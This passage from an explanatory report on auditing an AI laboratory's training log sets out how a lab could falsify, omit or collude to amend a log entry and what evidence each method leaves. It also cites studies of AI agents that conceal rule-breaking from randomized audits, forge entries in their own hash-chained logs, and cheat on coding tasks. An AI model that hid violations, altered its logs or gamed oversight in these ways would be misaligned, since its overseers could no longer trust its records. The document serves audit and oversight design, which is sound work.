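| Data supplier's delivery log | The laboratory downloaded novels-b on 12 January | It may have wanted the text for another project |
| Computing bill from a cloud company | The laboratory used more processor time than its log explains | Failed runs, tests and other models also use processor time |
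| Electricity use | The machines were busy during a supposedly idle night | Power use doesn't show what the machines computed |
| Accounts from present and former staff | A manager told the engineer to load novels-b | People forget, hold grudges or fear for their jobs |

Bills are more likely to reveal a large falsification than a small one. Suppose each segment takes 64 GPUs four hours, or 256 GPU-hours, so the whole run takes 25,600. If the laboratory secretly retrains segments 63 to 100 without novels-b, it uses another 9,728 GPU-hours, and the auditor can ask what they were for. If it leaves one segment out of the log, the difference is only 1%, which the auditor could easily mistake for failed jobs.

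A laboratory that owns its data centre has no cloud bill. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* suggests a check for a related problem, the smuggling of AI chips. Auditors would visit data centres at random, compare the number of servers with the number they expect, and inspect a few servers more closely. Such a visit can reveal undeclared servers, but not how the declared ones were used in the past.

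Public traces can also correct a company's account. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes a dataset that the research organisation Transluce and others built from traces AI agents had left in public places. The dataset moved the earliest known activity of this kind from May 2026 to March 2026, two months before any incident the developers had disclosed, and possibly to November 2025.

An auditor might read a log of 100 segment entries in an afternoon, but larger records can be expensive to read. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read the agents' transcripts, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). *Agent Risks and Oversight* (MINT Research, 2026) notes that those models repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and sounded too confident. If an auditor uses AI in this way, a person should reread a random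 sample of the material.

### Segment 63 in five versions

In each of these versions, the machines trained on novels-b in segment 63 and the laboratory wants the record to name novels-a.

If the laboratory edits the entry in June, long after the witnesses signed, the falsification is easiest to catch, because the first 63 entries no longer produce the log head from January. The auditor may also be able to recover the original entry. If the laboratory changed only the dataset's name, the auditor can put "novels-b" back, recompute the log head and check whether it matches the one from January. If other fields changed too, the auditor will probably need an outside copy of the entry.

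If the laboratory replaces the honest entry at noon on 14 January, before the witnesses sign that night, comparing log heads won't reveal the change. If the laboratory forgot to replace the data-order file, its contents will contradict the new entry. If it replaced that file too, the auditor has to rely on replay and outside records, unless somebody received the original entry that morning and kept it.

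An entry that is false when written looks much the same to the auditor. Dai and colleagues also tested this by having an agent program omit or invent messages while it kept its own hash-chained log. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. The auditor's best chance of catching a false entry for segment 63 is a replay or the memory test, but the ten random replays will probably miss the segment, and the memory test will pass it if the laboratory trained on both datasets. If both checks miss the false entry and no outsider knows about novels-b, the audit will not reveal it.

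The laboratory could also leave segment 63 out. If it writes no entry, steps 6,201 to 6,300 are missing, and segment 64 starts from a checkpoint of unknown origin. A more careful laboratory would declare a run of 9,900 steps, renumber the later segments and claim that the original segment 64 started from checkpoint 62. This would hide the gap in the log, but the weights would have moved unusually far in that segment, which the auditor can measure from the saved checkpoints. A replay of the segment would also fall short of its recorded end.

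In the last version, five of the seven members who vote on amendments collude with the laboratory and approve a "correction" from novels-b to novels-a. The votes are valid, so the auditor can't detect the lie from the signatures. But the old entry is still in the log, and the auditor replays every amended segment, once with each dataset. If only the replay with novels-b reproduces checkpoint 63, the correction is false. The colluding members could prevent this test by approving the removal of the dataset's name and helping to destroy the checkpoints and data. The regulator's sealed copy of the text would then be the best evidence, provided the regulator isn't one of the five.

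### Falsifications and the evidence they leave

The table adds five other cases, some of which may have innocent causes.

| What happened | Sign in the record | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Edit before the first witnessed log head | None, if the laboratory is thorough | An earlier copy of the entry, a replay or outside records |
| Edit after it | An old log head doesn't match | One witnessed log head from before the edit |
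| Segment left out | Missing steps, or an unusually large change in the weights | The planned number of steps and the saved weights |
| Entry false when written | None | A replay, a memory test or outside records |
| False correction by a colluding quorum | An amendment with valid votes | A replay with both datasets, and the documents the members saw |
| Entry signed with a stolen key | Perhaps an odd time or an action nobody remembers | The date of the theft and witnessed log heads from before it |
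| Backdated approval | Its date is much earlier than the first log head that covers it | Log heads with outside dates |
| Lost or destroyed file | A digest without a file | Backups, deletion entries or outside copies |
| Refusal to open a checkpoint | A digest that the auditor can't test | Access to the file, or a proof about its contents |
| Second training run that nobody logged | None | Bills, power use, server counts, chip snapshots or staff accounts |

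A stolen key casts doubt on honest entries as well as forged ones. In *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental format for records of AI decisions, a signature no longer counts as evidence of who wrote a record once the checker has revoked the key, whatever date the writer put on the record. Otherwise a thief could date forgeries before the theft. But a laboratory could exploit such a rule by reporting a theft in June to disown an honest entry from January. If witnesses signed a log head covering that entry in January, the laboratory has to explain how the thief got the key five months before the reported theft.

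If an approval dated 13 January first appears under June's log heads, it may have been backdated, or the head of testing may have signed it on paper in January and forgotten to file it. The auditor should ask to see the signed paper.

Files also get lost for ordinary reasons, so the auditor can look at which ones are missing. If five of 100 checkpoints disappeared at random, both checkpoints 62 and 63 would be missing about once in 500 cases. But disks don't fail at random, and neighbouring checkpoints may be on the same disk, so the auditor should find out where the missing files were stored and whether other files from that disk also disappeared.

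A laboratory that refuses to open a checkpoint shouldn't end up better off than one that fails the check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a rule for a different kind of audit that would also suit this one. If the auditors can't assess a contribution, it is held under the same restrictions as one that failed, until the audit meeting takes place. The regulator could likewise forbid the sale of model-a until the laboratory opens checkpoint 62. If the laboratory objects because the file is secret, it can open it inside a trusted cluster.

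An unlogged run is the hardest case because the auditor has no entry to start from. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a study of restraint between states, recommends registers of computing power and audits of facilities as sources of evidence. Those measures suit large projects best. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the scale at which detection is possible at the equivalent of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but it bases this figure on a single analysis and warns of large uncertainty when somebody is actively hiding the work. A secret run on 64 GPUs would be far smaller, and the most likely way to discover it may be through an engineer who talks about it.

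### More audits, better hiding

The regulator may want to audit more often, but the remaining cheats could then learn to hide better. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, study this with an economic model of a company that audits its own AI agent. The company commits in advance to a random choice of audits and decides how heavily to penalise the agent in training. The agent knows the odds and chooses whether to break a rule and, if so, how much effort to spend hiding it.

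In a simplified version with invented numbers, an audit finds 80% of open violations and 20% of hidden ones. Hiding a violation subtracts 4 units from the agent's gain, and being caught subtracts 50. The agent picks the option with the highest expected net gain.

| | Agent that gains 5 from a violation | Agent that gains 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of an audit | Breaks the rule openly; caught 8% of the time | Breaks the rule openly; caught 8% of the time |
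| 20% chance of an audit | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule and hides it; caught 4% of the time |

Doubling the audits deters one agent and halves the chance of catching the other. A company that looked only at how often it caught the remaining violator might think things had improved more than they had. Gans and Holden show that an agent that keeps breaking the rules can also do more harm to outsiders than before.

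They calculate how frequent audits have to be for each way of breaking the rule. In simplified form:

```
                 gain − cost of hiding
audits needed = --------------------------------------------
                 chance that an audit finds it × penalty
```

For the agent that gains 10 and hides it, the required audit rate is 6 / (0.2 × 50), or 60%. With a penalty of 5,000, it falls to 0.6%, so rare audits are enough if the penalty is very large. But if the agent can erase all the evidence for less than it gains, audits will find nothing, and no audit rate or penalty will deter it. The company then has to protect the evidence, make hiding harder or reduce the gain, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping. Even with large penalties, audits must also be frequent if the agent can use resources to find out beforehand whether one is coming.

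This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results follow from its theoretical assumptions, not from measurements. Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face intrusion and conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived, but that the penalty the agents expected was too small and the scoring method was fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about. This is a plausible reading of one case after the fact, and other explanations may also fit.

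The model also fits a laboratory less well than an AI agent. A regulator doesn't train the laboratory and can't set a fine of any size, because the law and the laboratory's wealth limit it. Even without any hiding, the fine may have to be large. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, gives this condition for a cheat who cares only about the average result:

```
penalty / gain  >  chance of escaping / chance of detection
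```

If one segment in 100 is false and an auditor replays ten of them, the chance of detection is at most 10%, so the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. *ReplayAudit* didn't measure whether such penalties deter anyone.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulated firm that can redesign its violation, which is closer to the laboratory's case. The paper finds that buying some AI monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterring the firm, especially if people have to review every alarm. This gives the auditor a reason to keep false alarms rare before adding more checks.

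*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) offers a little evidence on how AI models respond to rules and the threat of review. It gave models coding tasks on which they could cheat. In the registered test, threatening a review deterred only one of the models, whereas stating the rule in one sentence stopped the cheating in all of them. The models couldn't alter their logs, so the experiment doesn't test Gans and Holden's main prediction. Stating the rule may also not be enough to deter a laboratory that stands to lose a lawsuit.

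### How to word a finding

An audit can find no problems because the record is honest or because the falsification was well hidden, so the wording of its findings matters. "Unchanged since 14 January" means that the entries match a log head that witnesses signed that night. "Complete" also requires a list of what the record should contain, such as all 10,000 steps of the run. "True" requires evidence that the machines did what the entries describe, because a log can be unchanged and complete even if its entries are false.

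Abak's format makes a similar distinction. It has three grades, none of which shows that the reported event happened. The lowest means only that a record is well formed and its digest is correct. The middle grade adds a signature from an accepted key, and the highest adds a recent log head signed by an independent witness.

The format also distinguishes a check that failed from one that nobody could carry out. If one check fails, the overall result is a failure. If none fails but some evidence is missing, the result is "incomplete", and the checks that passed don't make up for it. For the laboratory, an honest finding might read:

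```
Unchanged:     The 100 segment entries match all the log heads
               collected from the witnesses and the regulator.
Complete:      The entries cover steps 1 to 10,000. The audit did
               not look for other training runs.
True:          Ten randomly chosen segments led to the recorded
               checkpoints within the agreed tolerance. A sample
               of this size would probably miss one false segment.
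Not assessed:  Segment 63. The laboratory refused to open
               checkpoint 62.
Result:        Incomplete
```

The auditor should report the date of the witnesses' signatures rather than the date in the entry, which the laboratory chose. The auditor should also avoid the word "fraud" without evidence of intent, because even two conflicting log heads with valid signatures could result from a stolen signing key or a badly restored backup.
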